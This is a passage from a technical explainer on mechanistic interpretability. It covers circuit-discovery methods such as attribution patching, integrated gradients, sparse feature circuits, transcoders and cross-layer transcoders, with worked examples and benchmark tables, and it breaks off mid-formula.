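with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge at once, and averaged over their tasks, the scores recovered known circuits better than earlier methods did.

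The estimate extrapolates linearly from the slope at one point, so it can fail when a neuron switches on or off along the way. In the example with two redundant inputs, the slope in each input is 0 at (1, 1), so both edges get a score of 0. Exact patching of one edge at a time also gives 0 for both.

Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each edge gets a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to the true effect of removing both.

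Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared circuits of about 250 edges for subject-verb agreement, found with exact patching, plain attribution patching and integrated gradients. The attribution patching circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the integrated gradients circuit did, but its faithfulness was poor, while the other two had good faithfulness. The researchers suspect that it lacked one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the attribution patching estimate.

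For a common yardstick, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its scores, the circuit-model distance or CMD, uses the circuit faithfulness f of circuits C_k that contain a share k of the model's edges:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The table shows some of their results for indirect object identification and for multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Lower values are better, and 0 is perfect. UGS, like Edge Pruning, learns masks on edges. The original comparison included neither ACDC nor Edge Pruning.

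| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Across all tasks and models, integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could run it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

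CMD is not very informative about very small circuits, however, because the integral weights all circuit sizes equally. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with less than 2% of the edges and everything with more would still score 0.02. The Edge Pruning circuits described above have less than 2% of the edges.

Later entries mostly combine or refine the leading methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One uses integrated-gradient scores as starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, then averages the result with three kinds of attribution score. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept edges whose scores were consistent across resampled data and chose among them by integer programming. They report more faithful circuits than earlier methods on several of the benchmark's tasks. Arora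 and colleagues replaced the gradient with RelP, an attribution rule another team published in 2025, and found that it also works well between large components.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, 2026) instead trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits. In the median of 16 held-out cases, the network ranked a true circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit about 95% of the time. The models were small and built to contain those circuits, so this result can't be compared with the scores on the language tasks.

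Better rankings don't open the MLP, because the benchmark's nodes are typically attention heads and whole sublayers.

### Features around the MLP

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used much finer nodes. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of the six-layer Pythia-70M, the output of every attention and MLP sublayer, and the residual stream after each layer. For Gemma-2-2B they used SAEs published by others. They write each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, so the model's output doesn't change. Each feature activation and each error at each token position is a node in the graph.

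To find a circuit, they run the model on pairs of prompts and estimate each node's indirect effect with integrated gradients:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇_a m(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

with N = 10 and α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. Here the interpolation runs over the node's own activation rather than over the model's input. They average the estimates over the prompts and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

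The extra points improve the estimate in the two-neuron example from the previous section, C = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(a − b). At (1, 0.5), removing A has a true effect of −0.5, but attribution patching gives −1. With b fixed at 0.5, the slope of C with respect to a is 0 between a = 0 and a = 0.5, and 1 between a = 0.5 and a = 1. Four of the ten points have a slope of 1, so integrated gradients give −0.4, and the estimate approaches −0.5 as more points are added.

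Marks and colleagues found the first-order gradient estimate accurate for most nodes. It underestimated the effects of the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients gave better estimates.

An edge from a residual-stream feature u to a feature d of the MLP's output gets the weight

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to d, the middle one is how strongly d responds to u, and the last is the change in u between the prompts. The middle factor contains the MLP's Jacobian, so it depends on the prompt. For edges between the residual streams of consecutive layers, the method subtracts the paths that run through the attention and MLP nodes in between, which have their own edges. A second threshold then removes weak edges.

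On a single prompt, an edge's weight is therefore a local slope multiplied by a change in activation. In the published circuits, these weights are averaged over a dataset before taking absolute values, so an edge with a weight of +0.3 on half of the sentences and −0.3 on the other half averages to 0 and disappears. An edge that survives describes the dataset as a whole, but need not hold for any particular sentence or for other kinds of text.

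### Subject and verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence:

- "The parents", followed by "are" or "is"
- "The athlete that the managers", followed by "like" or "likes"
- "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does" or "do"
- "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have" or "has"

Each prompt has a partner whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and m is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. Circuit faithfulness was measured by mean ablation on held-out sentences.

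About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of Pythia's behaviour, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, while doing so with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The comparison favors the features in two ways. Marks and colleagues call any coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, including the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. They also count each error node as one node, although it holds a whole vector (512 numbers in Pythia-70M). They acknowledge that error nodes can't be fairly compared to neurons.

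The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, so they do not test the edges through the earliest MLPs. The reason is that early components tend to process specific words, and the held-out sentences contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit.

For closer study, they chose smaller circuits for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have". Pythia's circuit had 86 nodes and Gemma's had 223, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb form. Other features mark where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase ends.

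This description is much more informative than a list of heads and MLPs, but the circuit it covers recovers only about a fifth of the behaviour. Where an edge passes through an MLP, the circuit also doesn't show how the neurons turn one feature into the other.

### What the error nodes hide

In the 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues report that the errors of their Pythia SAEs made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but the circuits depended on them. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the MLPs and attention sublayers did less damage. The quality of the SAEs may explain part of the difference. Replacing a single MLP's output with its SAE reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.06 to 0.15, while replacing the residual stream after a layer raised it by 0.24 to 0.58.

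An edge from an error node shows that something the SAE missed affects the next feature, but it doesn't identify what was missed. It could be noise that happens to affect that feature, a concept for which the SAE has no feature, or an intermediate result that the model has only partly computed.

The Alignment Forum post *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* examined this in Gemma's circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Ablating the circuit's residual error nodes destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of SAE features in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. So the errors seem to affect the output mainly by helping to produce these later features. The post suggests that the errors may contain intermediate features that several layers build together, the cross-layer superposition described in the previous section. The investigators wanted to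 check this with a crosscoder but got stuck training one, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to change what a classifier relies on, with a procedure called SHIFT. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They found a feature circuit for the classifier and inspected each feature by hand. In Pythia, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier's final layer on the same skewed data.

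The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often Pythia's classifier matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender, and its accuracy on profession for the worst of the four groups. A classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
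| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing 55 random features had almost no effect. For Gemma, removing the chosen features lowered accuracy more, and accuracy on the worst group was only 50.0%. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, close to the 93.1% of a classifier trained on balanced data.

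SHIFT is good evidence that people can interpret the features well enough to choose which to remove. It provides little evidence about the edges, because the procedure only inspects and deletes nodes and would work just as well if every edge through an MLP were wrong.

SAE features do not help with every task, either. In the benchmark's second track, Mueller and colleagues looked for the part of the residual stream that holds a particular variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice science question. In Gemma-2-2B, overwriting selected plain coordinates produced the predicted answer 82% of the time on average across layers, compared with 70% for overwriting selected SAE features.

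A later post, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, applied the idea behind Edge Pruning to SAE features. It replaced the threshold on integrated gradients with learned masks on the features, and reported smaller circuits that recover more of the behaviour. The masks again select nodes for a given task, so they don't give a general rule for what an MLP does with those nodes.

### Following a feature backwards

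An early attempt to find such a rule came from a two-week project by Dunefsky and colleagues, which they described in 2024 in *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a post on the Alignment Forum. They used MLP linearisation, which starts from a feature after the MLP and asks what direction before the MLP would activate it. Let v be the direction along which we read the feature. On a given token, the gradient of that reading with respect to the MLP's input x is

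g(x) = W_inᵀ D(x) W_outᵀ v

where D(x) again holds the slopes of the neurons' nonlinearities. One backward pass gives this vector, without a separate calculation for every upstream feature. Its dot product with the output of any earlier component estimates how much that component contributed.

The trace can continue through an attention head, which is linear once its attention weights are fixed. If the head reads with W_V and writes with W_O, the direction to look for at an earlier token is (W_O W_V)ᵀ g(x), scaled by the attention weight between the two tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues argue that tracing a feature's causes this way can reveal behaviour that other methods would miss. For instance, the text that activates a feature most strongly may show only one of several things the feature responds to.

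The weakness of g(x) is that, like any slope through an MLP, it applies only to one token in one text. The two-neuron example below illustrates this, with A again as the surname feature and B as the feature for sports reports.

| a, b | g(x), as weights on A and B | What C appears to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | (1, 3) | mainly sports reports |
| 1, 2 | (2, 2) | surnames and sports reports equally |
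| 0.5, 0.2 | (−1, 1) | sports reports, with surnames counting against |

Nothing in g(x) itself would tell a researcher who had studied only the third text that surnames have the opposite effect in the second.

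## How does a transcoder make the path through an MLP traceable?

A trace through an MLP's own neurons holds for only one token, so Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP during analysis with a transcoder, a much wider layer with only a few active units per token. They train the transcoder to produce the same outputs as the MLP from the same inputs, then trace the circuit through it. Ge and colleagues independently proposed the same method in 2024, and two other groups had suggested the idea earlier without exploring it.

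### Architecture and training

A transcoder has the same form as a ReLU MLP:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP. Each hidden unit is a feature with two vectors. Row i of W_enc is its encoder vector e_i, which determines when the feature activates. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector d_i, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation z_i. Training minimises

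‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

while the language model's own weights stay fixed. This loss differs from the loss of an SAE only in its target, which is the MLP's output instead of the input vector itself.

Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and trained them on 60 million tokens. In GPT-2 small, that makes 24,576 features per layer, compared with 3,072 neurons. Very few features are active at once. In one transcoder for Pythia-410M, a token activated 44 of the 32,768 features on average.

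### One fixed number per pair of features

Take a feature j in the transcoder of some later layer. Its activation is

z_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j)

where x is now the vector that enters the later layer's MLP. If the feature is on, the ReLU changes nothing, so apart from the constant b_j the activation is just e_j · x. Since x is the sum of the token's embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, the MLP in an earlier layer l contributes e_j · MLP_l to the activation of feature j.

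If the transcoder for layer l is accurate, we can put its output in place of the MLP's. Leaving out the constant b_dec, this gives

e_j · MLP_l ≈ e_j · Σ_i z_i d_i = Σ_i z_i (e_j · d_i)

Each term of the sum is the attribution from one earlier feature i to feature j. It equals the activation of feature i on the given input times a dot product that is the same for every input. This dot product replaces a sum over 3,072 neurons with a single number for each pair of features, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

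For example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions. An earlier transcoder has a feature for Polish surnames with the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a feature for sports reports with the decoder vector (0, −0.6, 0.8). A later feature F has the encoder vector (1, 0.5, 0) and a bias of −1. The dot product of F's encoder vector with the surname feature's decoder vector is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and with the sports feature's decoder vector it is −0.3.

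| | From Polish surname | From sports report | Sum with bias | Activation of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 | 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Text 2 | 1 × 1.1 = 1.1 | 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9 | −0.8 | 0 |

The surname feature increases F in both texts, though by different amounts. In the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, the surname's effect changed sign between texts.

The weights also help show whether F responds to surnames in general. Suppose the transcoder has another feature for English surnames, with the decoder vector (0.9, 0.3, 0.3). Its dot product with F's encoder vector is 1.05, so English surnames drive F almost as strongly as Polish ones. A researcher can learn this without a text containing an English surname. However, some large dot products may link features that never fire on the same text, and those connections don't matter in practice.

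### What the factorisation leaves out

The derivation assumes that F is on. In text 2, the surname feature contributes 1.1 but F stays off, so readers also need the threshold and the other contributions to interpret the attribution.

It also treats layer normalisation as a constant. Before each MLP, the model divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector's size. If an unrelated feature doubles the vector's length, it halves every other contribution to F. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply their attributions by a scaling constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation. So the attribution has a second input-dependent factor, but it is the same for every feature that contributes to F at that token.

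Finally, the factorisation describes the transcoder, and it carries over to the model only to the extent that the transcoder matches the MLP.

### Through attention heads

Many features depend on earlier tokens, and as in MLP linearisation, the trace can reach them through an attention head. Suppose that feature i is active at an earlier token s and that a head copies information from there to the current token. Its contribution to feature j is

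A × z_i × (e_j · W_O W_V d_i)

where A is the head's attention weight between the two tokens. With an attention weight of 0.6, an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5, the contribution is 0.9. The dot product again comes from the weights alone. The other two factors depend on the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given, so their circuits show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that token. Ge and colleagues also trace the attention scores, which softmax turns into weights, back to the features responsible for them. The score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one at each token. Each pair contributes the product of its two activations and a fixed number.

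In one application of this method, a sentence mentions "WebM" twice, and GPT-2 small has to predict "M" at the second "Web". A feature for "Web" at that token, paired with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the first "M", makes an induction head attend to the first "M". The head then copies information about the "M", and one "M" feature supplies 35% of the activation of a later feature that promotes single capital letters. The softmax still makes tokens compete for attention, so a token's score alone doesn't determine its attention weight.

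### Searching for paths

A single feature can have thousands of possible causes. To find the important ones, Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search that starts from the chosen feature and works backwards:

1. Calculate the attribution of every earlier transcoder feature at the same token, of every earlier attention head at every token it can attend to, and of the token's embedding.
2. Keep the N largest attributions.
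3. Treat each of these as a new target and repeat the calculation, so that the paths grow by one step per round.
4. After each round, keep only the N strongest paths.

The search then merges the paths into one graph. When two paths share their first steps, it counts the shared part once. If the transcoders were perfect and the graph contained every path, each node's attribution would equal the sum of the attributions on its incoming edges. In practice the search discards weak contributions, so it can miss a cause that consists of many weak ones.

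Ge and colleagues prune during a single backward pass from the output. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution, stops the gradient at any node whose attribution is below a threshold. Pruning after the pass would count paths toward a node's attribution even if they run through nodes that the final circuit leaves out. On 20 indirect object identification prompts, Hierarchical Attribution recovered more of the output than pruning afterwards did at every circuit size they compared.

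### Reading a feature from the vocabulary

The trace can also go all the way back to the tokens. If W_E holds the embedding vector of each token in the vocabulary as a column, then

W_Eᵀ e_j

contains one number per token. Dunefsky and colleagues call this vector the feature's de-embedding. It shows how much each of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer, the highest scores belonged to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to the endings of mainly Polish surnames.

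A de-embedding ignores everything the layers in between do to a token, so it is most useful for the first layer, where the MLP's input contains little besides the token itself. To interpret a feature in a later layer, a researcher can find the first-layer features most strongly connected to it and read their de-embeddings.

### Identifying a feature without reading the text

To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine features at random from layer 8 of GPT-2 small (the ninth layer, counting from 0) and tried to work out what each one responds to. Normally, a researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and then looks for a circuit to match. This invites confirmation bias, so they read no text and used only the positions where features were active, the attributions between those features, and the de-embeddings.

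Feature 355 had an activation of 11.91 at token 37 of one text. The path search led to the following clues:

| Token | Contributing features | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two first-layer features whose de-embeddings are variants of ";" | Semicolon |
| 36 | A first-layer feature for "1973", "1971", "1967" and similar | Year |
| 35 | A layer-6 feature with strong connections to first-layer features for "kowski" and "chenko", and for "Burnett" and "Hawkins" | Surname |
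| 31 | A first-layer feature for "(" | Opening parenthesis |

They concluded that feature 355 fires on semicolons in citations like "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". From a second text, they again inferred a parenthesis, a year and a semicolon, and they also found a feature for words such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When they finally looked at the texts, the first contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other texts that strongly activated the feature also fit the hypothesis.

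For the surname clue, the fixed connection weights showed that the layer-6 feature responds to both Eastern European and English names. An analysis of this text alone could not have shown this, because the text contains only one surname at that point.

Many of the citations have a comma before the year, but the circuit did not include a comma feature. This omission was correct, since feature 355 had an activation of 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 on the same text without the comma. When transcoders replaced all the preceding MLPs, both values fell to about 4.9, so the replacement layers reproduced less than half of the feature's activation even though the circuit had identified the right inputs.

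Dunefsky and colleagues count five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one of the successes, they correctly predicted that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. Many first-layer features respond to a single token, so their activations nearly reveal the text. For this reason, the researchers did not use these activations in seven of the nine studies, four of which succeeded.

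The researchers' guesses were less accurate for some features. They guessed that feature 235 responds to past-tense synonyms of "catch", but it responds only to "caught", and mainly when the word is a participle. In the original model, its activation is 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the values are 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders blurred a distinction that is clear in the original model. They guessed that feature 9030 responds to biology as a subject of study, but chemistry, psychology and economics activate it too. Fixed connections should help avoid such overly narrow readings, but a researcher still has to find the right connections to look at.

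### The greater-than task

The most detailed comparison with neurons comes from a task that earlier circuit work had already examined. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. For a start year YY, they measured

Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

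where p_y is the probability of the continuation y. If the model gives 85% to later years and 5% to the start year and earlier ones, the score is 0.80. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 0.817.

They found that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it. To test this circuit, they fed the rest of the model a sentence whose start year ended in 01, and the score remained at 0.727. When they instead fed the 01 sentence to the circuit and the normal sentence to the rest of the model, the score fell to −0.366. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the scores of the years after the start year.

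Hanna and colleagues then examined the neurons of the MLP in layer 10. They replaced each neuron's direct contribution to the output with its value on the 01 sentence, which made almost no difference for most neurons. Even the most important neurons could not compute greater-than on their own, because a neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. The pattern of years it raises and lowers therefore has a fixed shape, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, and adding more made it sharper. These experiments locate the computation, but the individual neurons have no obvious roles in it.

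Dunefsky and colleagues used the 100 prompts from "The war lasted from 1700 to 17" to "The war lasted from 1799 to 17". On a single prompt, their path search found layer-10 transcoder features that receive information through head 1 of layer 9, which agrees with the earlier circuit. They then looked at the fixed connections from first-layer features through this head to the layer-10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts. The strongest connections came from first-layer features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embeddings, although only 100 of the vocabulary's tokens are two-digit numbers. So the weights alone showed that these features take numbers as input.

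For the output side, they calculated how much each feature's decoder vector raises the score of each year. The three features that varied most each respond to start years in a certain range, raising the scores of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature writes a vector of fixed shape, but if it is active only for start years in, say, the thirties, that shape is roughly right for all of them. A few such features with different ranges can together approximate greater-than.

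To find out how many features this takes, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts. They kept the top k, set the rest of the layer to zero and measured the score. With fewer than 24 features or neurons kept, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, caused a sharp drop in performance. When they removed it, performance recovered, though not to the level of the original model.

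They suggest that feature 5315 may do harm because it raises all years about equally. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score uses probabilities calculated only among the year tokens, and adding the same amount to every year doesn't change them. The feature could still do harm indirectly, for example by lengthening the vector before the final normalisation, which would shrink the differences between years.

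The result is evidence that transcoders describe this MLP compactly on this task. But variance is a crude way to choose neurons. Ranking them by their effect on the output, as Hanna and colleagues had done, might have made the neuron curve steeper. Dunefsky and colleagues also identified which feature to remove only after seeing the drop.

### Are transcoders as good as SAEs?

Fixed connections would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to interpret than SAE features, or if transcoders imitated the MLP poorly. To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues had a rater assess 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The rater saw the texts that activated each feature most strongly, with the features in mixed order, and did not know which features came from the transcoder. The transcoder and the SAE were about equally sparse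 and raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but fires on one token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The features in the last row are also counted in the first. With samples this small, the difference between 41 and 38 could easily be due to chance. The difference between 6 and 16 is larger, and suggests that fewer of the transcoder's features merely detect a particular word.

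"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compares transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, training both with several sparsity penalties. Each transcoder's or SAE's output was substituted for an MLP's output to measure how much the model's prediction loss rose over 3.2 million tokens. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. However, the learning rate was tuned on transcoders and then reused for the SAEs, and the paper acknowledges that SAEs might come out ahead with better settings.

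These tests replace one MLP with a transcoder, but a circuit may run through many. The losses can be much greater when transcoders replace all the earlier MLPs, as the drop from 12.5 to 4.9 in the citation example shows.

### Skip transcoders

Later measurements were less favourable to plain transcoders. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder features easier to interpret than SAE features, but the transcoders imitated the MLPs of Pythia-160M slightly worse. They suggest this is probably because a transcoder with 32 active features can change its output in at most 32 directions in response to small changes in the input, while an MLP can change its output in many more.

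They therefore added a linear shortcut from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. W_skip starts at zero and training adjusts it along with the other weights. The matrix can represent the roughly linear part of the MLP, so the features only need to represent the rest.

Paulo and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model explain each feature from texts that activate it. A second run of the model then used the explanation to judge new examples. The "fuzzing" score in the table is how accurately it judged whether highlighted words activate the feature. The loss columns show how much the language model's loss rises when the substitute replaces an MLP. All of these runs used k = 32.

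| Model | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Loss: SAE | Loss: transcoder | Loss: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did best on both measures in every model tested. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted skip transcoders as its main architecture for these reasons.

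Paulo and colleagues did not trace any circuits, although they expect skip transcoders to help with this. The skip connection keeps the edges input-invariant, because a skip transcoder between features i and j adds the term z_i (e_j · W_skip d_i) to the attribution, which is again an activation times a fixed number. But W_skip is a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted, and the more of the MLP's computation it accounts for, the less the features explain. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit explains more.

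### Transcoders for current open models

Researchers no longer have to train their own transcoders for every study. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, includes transcoders for Gemma 3, and other groups have published sets for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares all three with neurons, and its subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

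The Qwen 3 set covers models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 163,840 features per layer. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, so its transcoders have about 6.6 million features in total. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this set in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to study sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take into account that "accountant" comes next. They found features for the planned word that were already active before the article.

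When they set these features to zero, the models became worse at producing "an". When they multiplied the features' activations by five on examples the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on examples where "a" was correct. They then repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, so that the planned word could influence the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, which is evidence that the path runs through the later features that promote "a" or "an", as the circuit indicated.

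Fixed attention patterns remain a limitation in such studies. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 transcoders to study how language models manage stored facts about a user. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating the ten most important features for extracting a fact from a conversation changed the probability of the model's answer by 0.70 more than ablating random features did. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.004. Mao and colleagues point out that such a null result applies only to the path through the MLPs, so the smaller model might still extract facts partly through its attention patterns.

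Each of these transcoders approximates a single MLP, so a feature that several layers build together takes up several nodes in the circuit. Cross-layer transcoders avoid some of this duplication because their features can write to many layers. Hanna and Ameisen note that cross-layer transcoders are generally sparser at the same reconstruction error, but take more computation to train and more memory to use.

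## How is a circuit traced for one prompt with cross-layer transcoders?

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how to turn a single prompt into a graph of features. The features come from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many later studies use this procedure, with either CLTs or per-layer transcoders.

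### What a CLT learns

A CLT has one encoder for each layer. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.6 stays 0.6 and an input of 0.4 becomes 0.

Each layer's features also have a separate decoder for every layer they write to. The CLT predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write there:

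ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

If the MLPs of layers 3, 4 and 5 each write part of the concept "Polish surname", per-layer transcoders need three features for it. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that reads at layer 3 and has a different output vector for each of the three layers.

Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

Here y^ℓ is the MLP's actual output, c is a constant, and ‖d_i^ℓ‖ is the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. The function tanh rises quickly, then levels off at 1: tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. A feature that is clearly active therefore contributes about 1 to the penalty however strongly it fires, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than a sum of activations would be. Because the penalty includes the length of the output vectors, the CLT can't reduce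 it by making activations smaller and output vectors longer.

The extra decoders make a CLT large. Ameisen and colleagues worked mainly with a small 18-layer research model that has MLPs in 17 of its layers. A CLT for it needs 17 encoders and 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 decoders, while per-layer transcoders need only 17 of each.

They trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model, and CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The 18-layer model's largest CLT had an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%, so it missed considerably more of the model's computation.

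### From a replacement model to a local one

The simplest way to use a CLT is to replace all the MLP outputs with its predictions and run the result as a language model. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They selected prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, which excludes the easiest cases.

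The match is imperfect partly because errors accumulate. Each layer of the replacement model receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and store its internal values. They then add an error term to the replacement model at every layer and token: y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, the part of the MLP's output that the CLT did not predict. They also freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation denominators at their stored values.

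On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model, but it may compute them differently. If the input or activations change, the two models can behave very differently.

These steps remove every nonlinearity between features. The CLT has replaced the MLPs' neurons, and the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are now constants. The only nonlinearities left are the thresholds of the features themselves, which are the nodes of the graph, so the edges between them are linear.

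### Why the edges add up exactly

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features at each token, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the errors, and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} e_t · (J_ℓ d_s^ℓ)

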